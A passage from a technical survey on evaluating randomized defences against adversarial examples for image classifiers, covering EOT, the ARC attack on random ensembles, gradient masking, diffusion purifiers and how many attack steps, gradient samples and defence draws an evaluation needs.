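All the attacks except the baseline used a shared order, so part of the apparent benefit of the new loss may come from that. Two other comparisons are cleaner. With momentum but neither the new loss nor the skip gradient method, accuracy was 23%, and adding both lowered it to 6%. With both but no momentum, accuracy was 51%. Momentum therefore made the largest difference, but the other changes also helped.

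The gap may be smaller on CIFAR-10 because its images are low-resolution. Some of the transformations work poorly at low resolution, so the tuned defence probably uses milder ones, whose gradients would vary less. The defence did worse than two networks without randomness that had undergone adversarial training (training on adversarial examples), which scored 45.30% and 46.89% on CIFAR-10, and 37.10% and 33.19% on Imagenette. When Sitawarin and colleagues added adversarial training to the random defence, it reached 41.30% on CIFAR-10 but only 8.68% on Imagenette.

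Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues also added momentum to EOT, in an attack called MIME (*Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning*, 2022). They tested it on CIFAR-10 against the original form of BaRT, including its non-differentiable transformations. Accuracy fell from 98.4% to 3.4% when BaRT applied one transformation per image, and from 92.5% to 43.5% when it applied ten. The 43.5% figure is probably too high, because the attack took only ten steps, each a tenth of the perturbation budget. The paper compares MIME with APGD and with a momentum attack that does no averaging, so it does not isolate what momentum adds to EOT. In 2025, *DRIFT* reported robust accuracy below 10% for BaRT on two networks, even at a smaller budget of 4/255.

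### Randomly chosen models and the wrong objective

Momentum and larger samples help when the attacker has a poor estimate of the average gradient, but some defences can survive even an attacker who knows it exactly. In 2020 Pinot and colleagues proposed a defence that picks one of two models at random for each image. The first model has ordinary adversarial training, and the second is trained on adversarial examples made for the first. With only two models, the attacker can compute the expected loss exactly, without sampling. PGD on this loss suggested that the pair was about 15 percentage points more robust than a single adversarially trained model.

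Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, showed that the gain came from the attack's objective. Their proof concerns linear classifiers with two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1. Model i has the score wᵢ · x + bᵢ, and the defence picks it with probability αᵢ. The gradient of the expected cross-entropy loss is then

−y · (α₁λ₁w₁ + α₂λ₂w₂ + …)

where each λᵢ lies between 0 and 1 and is larger for models that do worse on the image. This gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of a single linear model whose weights are the sum in brackets. Each step of PGD on the expected loss is therefore a step against that blended model, which the defence may never use.

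Their main theorem is that such an attack is not "consistent", meaning that it can fail to lower the average accuracy on an image that all the models classify correctly, even when some perturbation within the budget would fool at least one of them. The proof uses two models with opposite weights. In a simple version, the attacker can change one number, δ, and the two models score the true class 1 + δ and 1 − δ, where a negative score means a mistake. At δ = 0 the two gradients cancel and PGD cannot move, although δ = 2 would fool the second model.

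A random start avoids this problem because, away from δ = 0, the gradient pushes δ further out until one model fails. The published proof also assumes a starting point where the gradients cancel exactly, which a random start would almost never land on. The proof therefore shows that PGD on the expected loss can fail, but not that it usually does.

Dbouk and Shanbhag give another example, in which PGD fails wherever it starts. Two models have boundaries in different directions, and the budget is large enough to cross either one but not both. Suppose the directions are at right angles, each boundary is 0.9 away and the ℓ2 budget is 1. Moving straight towards one boundary fools that model, so the defence is wrong half the time. Moving diagonally between the two takes the image only 0.71 towards each boundary, which fools neither model. But the diagonal move has the higher expected loss, 0.60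 against 0.54, so PGD chooses it. PGD has then maximised its objective correctly, but the defence's measured accuracy is 100%, when moving towards one boundary would have reduced it to 50%.

Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack, ARC (Attacking Randomized ensembles of Classifiers), goes through the models one at a time in each iteration, starting with the one that the defence uses most often.

1. Approximate the model by a linear one around the current image and find its nearest decision boundary.
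2. Add enough movement towards that boundary to the current perturbation to cross it, then rescale the result to the allowed step size.
3. Keep the change if the average accuracy of all the models on this image has not risen.

ARC is provably consistent for linear classifiers with two classes. For neural networks, the linear approximation holds only near the current image, so the evidence for ARC is experimental. The figures below are robust accuracies under ℓ∞ budgets of 8/255, or 4/255 on ImageNet. SVHN contains photos of house numbers, and CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but with a hundred classes.

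| Dataset | Single model, PGD | Random pair, PGD on the expected loss | Random pair, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 53.55% | 65.99% | 52.01% |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.66% | 61.10% | 40.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.29% | 33.37% | 17.45% |
| ImageNet | 24.33% | 35.92% | 19.54% |

Under ARC, the random pair was less robust than the single model on every dataset. Dbouk and Shanbhag also varied how often the defence picked each model, and accuracy under ARC was highest when the defence never used the second model.

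Random starts did not strengthen PGD on CIFAR-10. One random start raised measured accuracy from 61.10% to 62.80%, and choosing the best of ten raised it to 62.95%. The attack chooses among restarts by expected loss, and a higher expected loss can go with fewer mistakes, as in the example above. Restarts may therefore fail to lower measured accuracy, although an evaluator would normally expect them to.

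The difference was larger still for three models that the DVERGE training method had made vulnerable to different perturbations. Each model correctly classified about 87% of the adversarial examples made for another model, but none of those made for itself. When each model was equally likely to be picked, accuracy was 43.36% under PGD on the expected loss and 14.88% under ARC. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) later improved ARC by visiting the models in random order, which avoids favouring some of them. On CIFAR-10 ensembles that picked each model equally often, this version beat both the original ARC and PGD with EOT.

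Averaging still works well against some random ensembles. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa, 2024) combined three adversarially trained networks of different designs. In the least robust of its ensembles, plain PGD, which used whichever network was drawn at each step, left accuracy at 64%. The randomised version of AutoAttack, which averages over 20 draws, lowered it to 29%. PGD attacks on each network separately had left an average of 30%. One shared perturbation cannot do better on average than the best separate perturbation for each network, so there was little room to lower accuracy further. PGD on the expected loss is therefore most misleading when the models' weaknesses conflict, as in ensembles trained to have different weaknesses.

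ARC has limited use because it needs a list of all the models, and a purifier that adds continuous noise has no such list. An attacker could run ARC on a sample of draws, but would risk overfitting to that sample.

### Gradients that stay masked after averaging

EOT assumes that each draw's gradient is useful and that the only problem is too much variation between draws. If every draw has a misleading gradient, averaging gives a precise estimate of a misleading direction.

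A defence called Ensemble Everything Everywhere had both problems. It makes several copies of the image at different resolutions, adds random noise to them and feeds them to one network. It then combines predictions from several layers using a rule called CrossMax. This rule subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest score across the layers. Each class's final score is its third-highest adjusted score. The random noise calls for EOT, but CrossMax would be difficult for a gradient attack even without noise, probably because only one layer's score counts for each class and a small change to the image can switch which layer that is.

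The defence's designers claimed 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained it with the official code and measured 61.8% with AutoAttack, in line with the designers' published code results. They then built their own attack in stages. The table gives accuracy on 100 test images at 8/255, averaged over ten scoring runs. Each row from PGD onwards keeps the changes above it.

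| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Plus transfer from a simplified model | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Plus EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Plus more steps, more draws and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Plain PGD beat AutoAttack, probably because its many steps averaged out some of the noise. The largest drop in accuracy came from transfer. Zhang and colleagues replaced CrossMax with a simple mean, built adversarial examples for this easier model and tested them on the real defence. Adding EOT lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by another five points. That probably understates its importance, because the final row also includes an increase to up to 100 draws per step.

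A separate experiment varied only the number of draws, using 100 steps of APGD on 32 CIFAR-10 images. Too few draws made the attack much weaker, but using more than 100 gave no consistent improvement. With 100 draws and the same simplified model, APGD reduced accuracy on the main test images to 16.4%. Starting with a larger perturbation budget, shrinking it to the permitted size, and using 1,000 steps reduced accuracy to 13.8%. Two differently built attacks therefore gave similar results, although both relied on the same replacement for CrossMax.

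Two simple checks would have shown that the original evaluation was unreliable. Zhang and colleagues plotted the loss around an image and found that the surface was full of spikes. Fixing the random choices made it much smoother, and averaging over draws smoothed it partly. They also used an existing test that checks the attack instead of the defence. For this test, they retrained the last layer so that every image had an adversarial example nearby, then ran the original attack. It succeeded on only 60% of images, so its failures on the real defence were weak evidence of robustness.

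Boytsov and colleagues produced severe gradient masking using only ordinary, differentiable components, whereas CrossMax at least looks like an operation that could disturb gradients. They placed a small denoising network in front of a frozen, trained classifier and gave the denoiser at most one pass of adversarial training at a tiny learning rate. The denoiser has a direct connection from input to output, which normally helps gradients flow, and it leaves images almost unchanged.

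On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, PGD lowered the accuracy of one such model only from 91% to 88%. When the attacker bypassed the masking by computing the gradient as if the denoiser were absent, a simple form of BPDA, accuracy fell to 0%. Square, a gradient-free attack that tries random changes and keeps those that raise the loss, lowered accuracy to 1%.

That warning sign disappeared when Boytsov and colleagues combined three of these models and picked one at random for each query. Square compares the loss before and after a change to the input, and a random switch between models can hide the difference. Square now left accuracy at 74%. APGD with EOT followed by Square left it at 70%, because averaging over the models did not unmask the gradient of any one of them. PGD cut accuracy to 3% when the denoisers were bypassed.

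In a stronger version, the classifiers had first been adversarially trained with a small budget of 2/255. APGD with EOT and Square together left accuracy at 90.8%, which would have topped the RobustBench ranking at the time by a wide margin if the ranking had admitted randomised models. Adversarial examples made for the classifiers without their denoisers reduced accuracy to 18.2%.

### What a successful attack proves, and what survival does not

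A successful attack is strong evidence because anyone with the altered images can check it by measuring the perturbations and running the defence on new random draws. How the attacker found the images does not matter, so it is legitimate to use a simplified model or a crude substitute gradient.

The first version of the Ensemble Everything Everywhere re-evaluation contained a bug. The attack ran in several stages, and each stage measured its budget from the output of the previous one, so the final perturbations could be ten times too large. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's designers, found the mistake, and Zhang and colleagues corrected the attack. They now recommend saving the adversarial examples and checking them with a separate program. The corrected figures still contradict the original claim of robustness.

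A defence's survival under attack is much weaker evidence than its failure. Athalye and colleagues point out that one working attack is enough to break a defence, while its designer has to show that no attack can succeed. The nonzero figures above are therefore upper estimates of robustness. The 29.91% that remained in the random-transformation defence on CIFAR-10 may be real robustness, or a better attack may remove it.

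The robustness of recent defences is also uncertain. The randomised defence in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* has an accuracy of 86.81% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, 76.63% under the randomised version of AutoAttack and 76.10% under 100 steps of PGD. Its accuracy is 81.81% under Square, which does not use gradients, and the paper infers from the greater success of gradient attacks that the gradients are informative. This inference is weak for a randomised defence. In one of the ensembles that Boytsov and colleagues built, accuracy was also 81% under Square but 1% under the bypass attack. This does not show that the new defence is weak, but the paper warns that stronger adaptive attacks may lower its accuracy.

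*DRIFT* reports 64.17% accuracy under adaptive PGD and 61.23% under AutoAttack for its own defence on one network, while the same kinds of attack break BaRT. Their success against BaRT doesn't rule out that they miss weaknesses in DRIFT, because different defences can fail for different reasons. DRIFT stands for "Divergent Response in Filtered Transformations", which suggests that its filters may produce conflicting gradients, and conflicting gradients made the DVERGE models look robust to PGD on the expected loss. An attack like ARC would be a more informative test if someone could adapt it to the filters.

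Published re-evaluations are also a biased sample, since researchers have more reason to write up an attack that works than one that fails. The 2018 study by Athalye and colleagues partly avoids this problem because it covered a whole group of papers from one conference and reported its failures. It could not reduce the claimed robustness of two defences, both forms of adversarial training. The better-known one, by Mądry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 0.031. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues still described adversarial training as the notable exception among defences without a proof of robustness, all the others having been broken.

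## Experiments on iterations and samples per step

The re-evaluations above mostly changed several parts of an attack at once, so it is hard to tell from them how many steps (K) and draws per step (M) an attack needs. *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) varied the two numbers separately. It measured an attack's strength by the number of gradients computed for each image, K × M, so 100 steps with one draw each count the same as one step with 100 draws.

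This count does not always match running time. A graphics processor with enough memory can process all the draws of one step in parallel, but the steps must run one after another because each starts from the previous step's image.

### Defences that fall without averaging

Gao and colleagues first tested a defence that rotates each image by a random angle of up to 90 degrees in either direction. On 1,000 ImageNet images at 8/255, they compared two attacks that used 50 gradients each, one with ten steps and five draws per step, the other with 50 steps and one draw per step. Both fooled the defence on every image. When the attacks had to produce a chosen wrong label, both succeeded on 99.0% of images.

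They then repeated five published attacks that relied on averaging. They kept the original code but set M to 1 and adjusted the number and size of the steps.

| Defence | Published attack (K × M) | Success | Plain PGD (K) | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cropping | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | 500 × 10 | 100% | 500 | 100% |
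| Discontinuous activation | 100 × 1,000 | 100% | 40,000 | 98.4% |
| Noise-based detector | 100 × 40 | 100% | 4,000 | 96.1% |

Plain PGD broke the cropping, resizing and activation pruning defences with no more steps than the earlier attacks used. For resizing and padding, it needed 200 gradients instead of 30,000. The discontinuous activation is deterministic and keeps only the largest values in a layer. The earlier attack on it averaged over noisy copies of the image to smooth out the resulting jumps. The detector adds noise to an image and flags it if the classifier's output changes unusually little. Against these two defences, plain PGD needed thousands of steps and still succeeded slightly less often than the earlier attacks.

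Gao and colleagues attribute the results to noise cancelling out across the steps of a long attack. The original test of activation pruning used only one step, so the noise could not cancel in this way. A longer attack would have exposed that defence's weakness even without EOT.

The experiments tested when averaging starts to help, using attacks with 10 to 1,000 steps, 1 to 20 draws per step and four step sizes. The defence's prediction was the majority vote over 500 draws. The first experiment used one of BaRT's transformations, which adds noise of a random type and strength. Ten steps with ten draws and 100 steps with one draw both succeeded on nearly every image, so averaging gave no advantage.

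Randomised smoothing gave a different result. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.25 or 0.5, for pixel values from 0 to 1, and the attack had to produce one chosen wrong label. At 0.25, plain PGD did well if it ran for long enough. At 0.5, averaging worked better than plain PGD for the same number of gradients. With 1,000 gradients, 100 steps of ten draws succeeded on 40.3% of images, compared with 34.8% for 1,000 steps of one draw.

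Step size complicates that comparison. In the appendix to *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, plain PGD did best with small steps and PGD with averaged gradients did best with larger ones, probably because a more reliable gradient makes a larger step safe. The smallest step tested was 0.5/255. An attack with 1,000 noisy steps might have done better with a smaller one, so part of the 5.5-point gap may come from the choice of step sizes.

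Whether a defence is random enough for averaging to matter also depends on the classifier behind it. Gao and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 networks behind noise of 0.25, using 100 steps and 20 draws. The attack had a success rate of 1.1% against a network trained without such noise, but that network's accuracy on unaltered images was only 14.7%. Training on noisy images raised that accuracy to 77.9% and the attack's success rate to 29.5%. A usable classifier has to be insensitive to most of the defence's randomness, and the training that achieves this also makes it easier to attack. This limits how much a designer can gain by adding noise, and helps to explain why so many published defences were not random enough to need EOT.

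### Spending 100 gradients in two ways

Steps and samples can often replace each other, as the example of a single pixel shows. Suppose the pixel's gradient has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1, as in the earlier calculation of sign errors, and the attacker can compute at most 100 gradients.

| | K = 100, M = 1 | K = 5, M = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a step goes the right way | 0.54 | 0.67 |
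| Average net movement the right way | 8.0 steps | 1.7 steps |
| Standard deviation of the movement | 10.0 steps | 2.1 steps |
| Average divided by standard deviation | 0.80 | 0.82 |

The last row is the signal-to-noise ratio, and it is nearly the same for both attacks. As long as single steps remain unreliable, it is roughly

0.8 · √(K · M) · |mean| / standard deviation

so it depends on the total number of gradients and hardly at all on how the attacker divides them. The convergence formula that guided Sitawarin and colleagues has the same property. With M draws per step, its noise term, σ/√K, becomes σ/√(K · M).

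Step size is the first of three things the example leaves out. The two attacks have similar ratios but move the pixel very different distances, so the five-step attack needs steps nearly five times as large to move it equally far.

The second is projection, which stops the pixel at the edge of the budget. With the earlier budget of 8/255 and steps of 2/255, the attack with M = 1 again ends, on average, 26% of the way to the correct limit, and the attack with M = 20, which has only five steps, ends 40% of the way there. Reducing the step to 0.5/255 raises the figure for M = 1 to about 40%, and doubling it to 4/255 raises the figure for M = 20 to 48%. An evaluator who compares values of M at one fixed step size may therefore be measuring the effect of the step size.

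The third omission is that gradients change as the image moves. An attack with five steps estimates the gradient at only five points, and a direction that raised the loss at the start may lower it later, which favours more steps. When the gradient from a rare draw outweighs all the others, that favours more draws per step instead. The best split between steps and draws depends on the defence, and Gao and colleagues did not try to find a general rule.

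### Larger budgets against diffusion purifiers

Gao and colleagues suspected that the original test of DiffPure, which used 100 steps with 20 to 30 samples per step, was too weak. They argued that simpler defences had needed more. Their table only partly supports this argument, since three of its five defences were broken with 1,000 gradients or fewer. They could not run a proper test because attacking a batch of eight CIFAR-10 images took several hours on their graphics card.

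*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a later experiment on 1,024 images per dataset. The table shows robust accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The second row gives results for a version of DiffPure with a smaller diffusion model.

| Purifier | K = 20, M = 1 | K = 20, M = 10 | K = 200, M = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
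| DiffPure, CIFAR-10 | 69.04% | 55.96% | 48.93% |
| Smaller version, CIFAR-10 | 60.25% | 47.27% | 41.02% |
| Diffusion purifier, ImageNet | not reported | 46.92% | 35.31% |

Going from one draw to ten lowered DiffPure's accuracy by 13 points and GDMP's by 12. But the attack with ten draws computed ten times as many gradients. Liu and colleagues did not try 200 steps with one draw, so their results cannot show whether averaging was a better use of those gradients than a longer attack.

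Raising K and M together, from 200 gradients per image to 4,000, lowered DiffPure's accuracy by another seven points. Sun and colleagues obtained a similar accuracy, 47.98%, with the same K and M. Neither comparison includes a larger budget, so DiffPure's accuracy might fall further with one.

The original DiffPure test suffered more from poor gradients than from too few. It computed at least 2,000 gradients per image and measured 70.64% robust accuracy, while Liu and colleagues needed only 200 to reduce this to 55.96%. They computed exact gradients through the whole purifier and replaced AutoAttack with PGD.

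On ImageNet, the attack with the larger budget took about seven days on eight graphics cards, or 1.3 hours of one card's time per image. At this rate, testing all 50,000 validation images on the same cards would take almost a year, which explains why most evaluators stop earlier.

Liu and colleagues used 20 steps and ten draws for most of their results. Their appendix plots accuracy against the number of draws, M. Accuracy keeps falling as M grows, though more and more slowly, and they describe ten draws as a compromise between computation and accuracy. The curve supports that description, but it does not show that ten draws are enough.

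Such a compromise may still be good enough for comparing closely related defences. Liu and colleagues also trained DiffPure's diffusion model on adversarial perturbations, which raised robust accuracy by 6.2 points under the smaller attack and 6.8 points under the larger one. Switching attacks therefore changed the absolute scores a lot but hardly changed the measured benefit of the training. On ImageNet, however, the benefit fell from 1.1 points to 0.5, a difference too small to interpret with about a thousand images.

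Gains from extra draws also slowed in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), which attacks a simplified purifier and then tests the altered images on other defences. Five draws made the attack much more successful than one. Ten added little and took far longer, because the graphics processor lacked the memory to process them in parallel. Five draws are too few against some defences, though. The attack on Ensemble Everything Everywhere, the defence that combines predictions from several layers, kept improving until it averaged over about 100 draws.

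### Budgets in recent work

Evaluations from 2025 and 2026 use very different budgets. *NADD* (2026), *PurSAMERE* (2026), *TARO* (2026) and *MANI-Pure* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) each present a new image purifier. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) applies purification to sound recordings to protect systems that detect fake speech. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests purifiers that clean the images an AI agent sees before it acts.

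| Work | K | M | Gradients per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Lin and colleagues, main attack | 60 | 2 | 120 |
| *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* | 20 | 8 | 160 |
| *PurSAMERE* | 20 | 10 | 200 |
| *TARO* | 20 | 20 | 400 |
| *NADD*, ImageNet | 20 | 20 | 400 |
| *NADD*, CIFAR-10 | 200 | 20 | 4,000 |

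Only the CIFAR-10 test in *NADD* matches the larger budget of Liu and colleagues. The other tests use budgets at which diffusion purifiers were still losing many points as the budget grew. On ImageNet, *NADD* cuts K to 20, although the ImageNet purifier that Liu and colleagues tested lost almost 12 points when the budget rose from 200 to 4,000 gradients. These comparisons are only a guide, since other purifiers may need more or fewer gradients.

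*TARO* reports up to 88.56% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with a large classifier. Its attack uses twenty steps, which is few for such a strong claim, and approximates the gradient through the purifier in a single step, so it may be weak. The paper tested all the purifiers it reimplemented with the same budget. This makes the running times comparable but does not guarantee a fair ranking, because one defence may need a longer attack than another.

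Huang and colleagues support their choice of ten steps with a plot of robust accuracy against the number of steps, K. Accuracy stays almost flat for the purifiers but drops towards zero for classifiers without a defence, which they take to mean that ten steps are enough. For the number of samples per step, M, they rely on an earlier finding by Nie and colleagues that robustness settled once M passed ten.

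A flat curve can also mean that the attack is making no progress. Ten steps lowered DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about one point, from 86.52% on unaltered images to 85.55%, when the classifier was CLIP, a model trained on images and text. With a standard image classifier, DiffPure had an accuracy of 56.84% under PGD-EOT, close to the 55.96% that Liu and colleagues found.

Changing the classifier does not usually affect robust accuracy that much. When Liu and colleagues tested one purifier with five classifiers, robust accuracy ranged only from 46.09% to 52.54%. CLIP was not among them and may behave differently, but faulty gradients are at least as likely to explain the 85.55%. They would also keep the curve flat, because extra steps would not improve the attack.

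In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested defences that compress and restore an image before classifying it. These defences make no random choices, so only the number of steps, K, matters. Behind one compression model, ImageNet accuracy at 4/255 was 36.10% after ten steps, 23.30% after 50, 20.84% after 100 and 19.22% after 400. Stopping at ten steps would have nearly doubled the measured robustness. Behind another model, Hyperprior, accuracy was still 78.92% after 400 steps, almost the same as on unaltered images, but an attack with substitute gradients lowered it to 0.98%.

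### A convergence check on purifiers for AI agents

An attack has converged when further computation of the same kind no longer changes its result. Lin and colleagues tested for convergence in an attack on an agent that sees a web-shop page with five products and has to choose the one a user asked for. The attacker alters the photo of a wrong product by up to 64/255, a visible change, to make the agent choose that product.

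The main attack ran for 60 steps with two draws per step. For the check, Lin and colleagues continued it to 180 steps on 20 pages, reduced the step size along the way and added a restart with 100 steps of APGD. They did this for two purifiers, one that adds extra noise in the regions that matter most to the agent's model and one that adds the same amount everywhere.

| Purifier | After 60 steps | After the longer attack | Change, with 95% interval |
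|---|---|---|---|
| Extra noise in some regions | 97.5% | 95.0% | −2.5 points (−7.5 to 0.0) |
| Same noise everywhere | 95.0% | 80.0% | −15.0 points (−30.0 to −2.5) |

The two purifiers looked almost equally robust after 60 steps but were 15 points apart after the longer attack. The shorter attack was nearly sufficient for one purifier and clearly insufficient for the other, even though both faced the same K and M. With only 20 pages, the intervals are wide, and the true loss for the second purifier could be anywhere from a few points to 30.

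Lin and colleagues also raised M from two to eight at the end of the longer attack. Accuracy did not change for the purifier with equal noise, and fell by 2.5 points for the other. Two samples per step were therefore probably enough at this stage, and the shorter attack had been weak because it used too few steps. If they had raised K and M together, they could not have separated the effects of steps and samples.

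The changes measured on the 20 pages may not carry over to the main results, because on the full set of 60 pages the worst of several attacks left the purifiers at 57.5% and 50.8%, far below their scores on the 20. Lin and colleagues did not run the longer attack on all 60 pages, so they rightly treat the main figures as upper bounds.

### Finding a sufficient budget

No fixed K and M suit every defence, but an evaluator can search for a sufficient budget on a subset of images and then use it for the full test. The subset should be a random sample, and the defence has to reach its decisions in the same way throughout. The search could go as follows.

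1. Start with a moderate attack, such as 20 steps and ten draws, and try several step sizes. Gao and colleagues tried values from 0.5/255 to 4/255.
2. Double K with M fixed, and repeat until accuracy stops falling. Include smaller steps each time, because a longer attack can make use of them.
3. Return to a K that seemed sufficient and double M instead, this time including larger steps.
4. Double both together once more. Extra steps may help only after the gradient is reliable enough, and neither separate test would reveal that.
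5. Plot the loss after each step, measured on draws that the attack did not use.
6. Repeat the attack with larger perturbations.

The loss curve can show that the attack is still bringing many images closer to a mistake while accuracy stays level, because accuracy changes only when a predicted label does. If the loss is still rising at the last step, K is too small. If it barely rises, the gradients are probably the problem, and a larger budget is unlikely to help. Measuring the loss on separate random draws avoids mistaking overfitting for progress.

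Larger perturbations test whether the attack works when it should be easy. If the attacker may change every pixel by 128/255, every image can become the same flat grey, and no classifier can do better than guessing. Accuracy should fall towards that level at much smaller perturbations. Räber and colleagues ran 400 steps at 16/255 and measured 1.30% accuracy for the first of their two compression defences, but 77.84% for Hyperprior. When they replaced Hyperprior's gradient with random numbers, accuracy was 76.58%, so the real gradient helped the attack no more than noise did.

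This test can expose a broken attack, but an attack that passes may still be weak at small perturbations, where the defence's gradients can be misleading even if it fails at large ones. The accuracy to expect at large perturbations also depends on the task. Lin and colleagues still measured 30% and 35% accuracy at 128/255, but their attacker controlled only one of five photos and had to make the agent choose the product shown in it.

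To judge whether accuracy has stopped falling, an evaluator must estimate its uncertainty. For a robust accuracy near 50%, the 95% interval is about ±4.3 points with 512 images, the number that *NADD* uses, and about ±3.1 points with 1,024. Comparing two budgets on the same images narrows the interval, because only images whose result changes affect the difference. Suppose that, out of 512 images, the larger budget breaks 20 that survived the smaller one but fails on 8 that the smaller one broke. Accuracy then falls by 2.3 points, with a 95% interval from about 0.3 to 4.4. If the defence's claimed lead over a rival is three points, that interval is too wide to justify accepting the smaller budget, and the evaluator needs more images or a longer attack.

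## Experiments on how many draws the defence gets

An evaluator who has found a sufficient K and M still has to choose N, the number of draws that the defence combines into one answer. Changing N can change a defence's measured robustness even when the attacked images stay the same. Published evaluations use from one to several hundred draws. Some try to match N with M, although the two numbers serve different purposes.

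### What voting does to a score

Suppose the defence classifies an attacked image correctly with probability p on each draw, and all the wrong draws agree on one wrong class. A majority vote of N draws is then right with a probability of roughly

Φ( √N · (p − ½) / √( p(1 − p) ) )

| Correct on a single draw (p) | Vote of 51 correct | Vote of 101 correct |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 93% | 98% |
| 40% | 7% | 2% |

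The turning point is one half only because the wrong draws give the same class. If 40% of draws give the true class and two wrong classes get 30% each, a vote over many draws will nearly always return the true class. For a defence that averages its outputs, the turning point also depends on the confidence of each draw.

Under single-draw scoring, robust accuracy is the average of p over the test images. Under a very large vote, it is the share of images with p above one half. Suppose a strong attack leaves half the images at p = 90% and the other half at 30%. Single-draw scoring gives 60% and a large vote gives 50%. If a weaker attack lowers the second half only to 60%, single-draw scoring gives 75% and a large vote gives 100%. Voting lowers the score under the strong attack and raises it under the weak one, so the gap between the two attacks grows from 15 points to 50.

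Du and colleagues scored three purifiers on the same 510 CIFAR-10 images, with one draw and with 50. The attack ran for 100 steps with 20 draws per step, at budgets of 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2.

| Purifier and budget | Unaltered, N = 1 | Unaltered, N = 50 | Attacked, N = 1 | Attacked, N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, ℓ∞ | 88.82% | 93.33% | 43.53% | 41.76% |
| DiffPure, ℓ2 | 90.79% | 94.62% | 70.00% | 77.65% |
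| Discrete diffusion, ℓ∞ | 82.55% | 90.79% | 41.56% | 35.48% |
| Discrete diffusion, ℓ2 | 82.74% | 89.81% | 64.71% | 68.23% |
| Energy-based, ℓ∞ | 75.88% | 84.51% | 8.43% | 6.08% |
| Energy-based, ℓ2 | 75.88% | 84.51% | 41.96% | 41.76% |

Accuracy on unaltered images always rises with N, because the defence classifies most of those images correctly on most draws. Under attack, accuracy falls with N in all three ℓ∞ tests but rises in two of the three ℓ2 tests, where the attack leaves more images above the turning point.

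DiffPure's 1.8-point fall under the ℓ∞ attack is small enough to be chance, because the two DiffPure rows repeat the same single-draw measurement on unaltered images and those results differ by two points. DiffPure's 7.7-point rise under ℓ2 and the discrete purifier's 6.1-point fall are too large to explain this way.

Däubener and Fischer conclude that the number of draws used for a prediction does not influence robustness, which seems to conflict with the table. Their inequality for linear classifiers shows how both can be right. An attack of length ‖δ‖ leaves the image with a margin of

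margin − ‖g‖ · cos φ · ‖δ‖

If the defence averages its outputs over N draws, this remaining margin is an average of N single-draw margins. Its expected value is the same for every N, so in that sense robustness does not change, but its scatter shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. Less scatter means fewer wrong answers on inputs whose expected margin is positive and more on inputs whose expected margin is negative. Over a whole test set the gains and losses may cancel, as they nearly did for the energy-based purifier under ℓ2.

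By the same reasoning, the attacker does not gain when averaging on the defence's side brings its gradient closer to the attacker's direction. The averaged gradient is also shorter, and the two effects cancel in the product ‖g‖ · cos φ. With a total variance nine times the squared mean, as in the earlier examples, an average of 20 attack draws has a cosine of 0.26 with a single defence draw and 0.76 with an average of 50.

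### Noise in a single-draw score

Du and colleagues also measured how much the score varies. They ran three trials on the same 60 images against DiffPure, again with 20 attack draws per step.

| | N = 1 | N = 30 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial 1 | 48.33% | 55.00% | 55.00% |
| Trial 2 | 56.67% | 58.33% | 56.67% |
| Trial 3 | 58.33% | 60.00% | 58.33% |
| Standard deviation | 5.36 points | 2.55 points | 1.67 points |

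Each of the 60 images accounts for 1.67 percentage points, so with 50 draws the trials differ by a single image from one to the next. With one draw, the highest and lowest results are six images apart, so an evaluator who ran only one trial could have reported 48% or 58%.

Three trials are too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely, though. If the true spread were the same at N = 1 and N = 50, chance would produce a ratio this large in this direction about 9% of the time. The direction still matches theory. When n images are scored on a single draw each, the defence's randomness contributes a standard deviation of at most 0.5/√n, which is 6.5 points for 60 images. The observed 5.36 points is within that bound.

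For 510 images, the same limit is 2.2 points. Single-draw scoring is therefore much noisier on a small sample than in a full test, and larger trials should not be expected to show the same spread as these.

A noisy single-draw score does not by itself justify a larger N, because the evaluator can measure single-draw accuracy more precisely. With 60 saved images, the evaluator can score each one on 50 separate draws and report the share of all 3,000 answers that are right. This estimates single-draw accuracy with a standard deviation of at most 0.9 points, and the defence still answers from one draw. Taking a majority of the same 50 draws would instead measure the accuracy of a defence that votes. Both figures come from the same computation, so an evaluator could easily publish both.

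Du and colleagues define the defence as the deterministic classifier that would result from averaging over infinitely many purifications, and they approximate it with N draws. To choose N, they scored each attacked image ten times with 1, 20, 50 and 100 draws, and tested whether the logits of the true class and the strongest wrong class differed clearly. The share of images with a clear difference grew with N, and they chose 50 as a compromise between stability and computation time.

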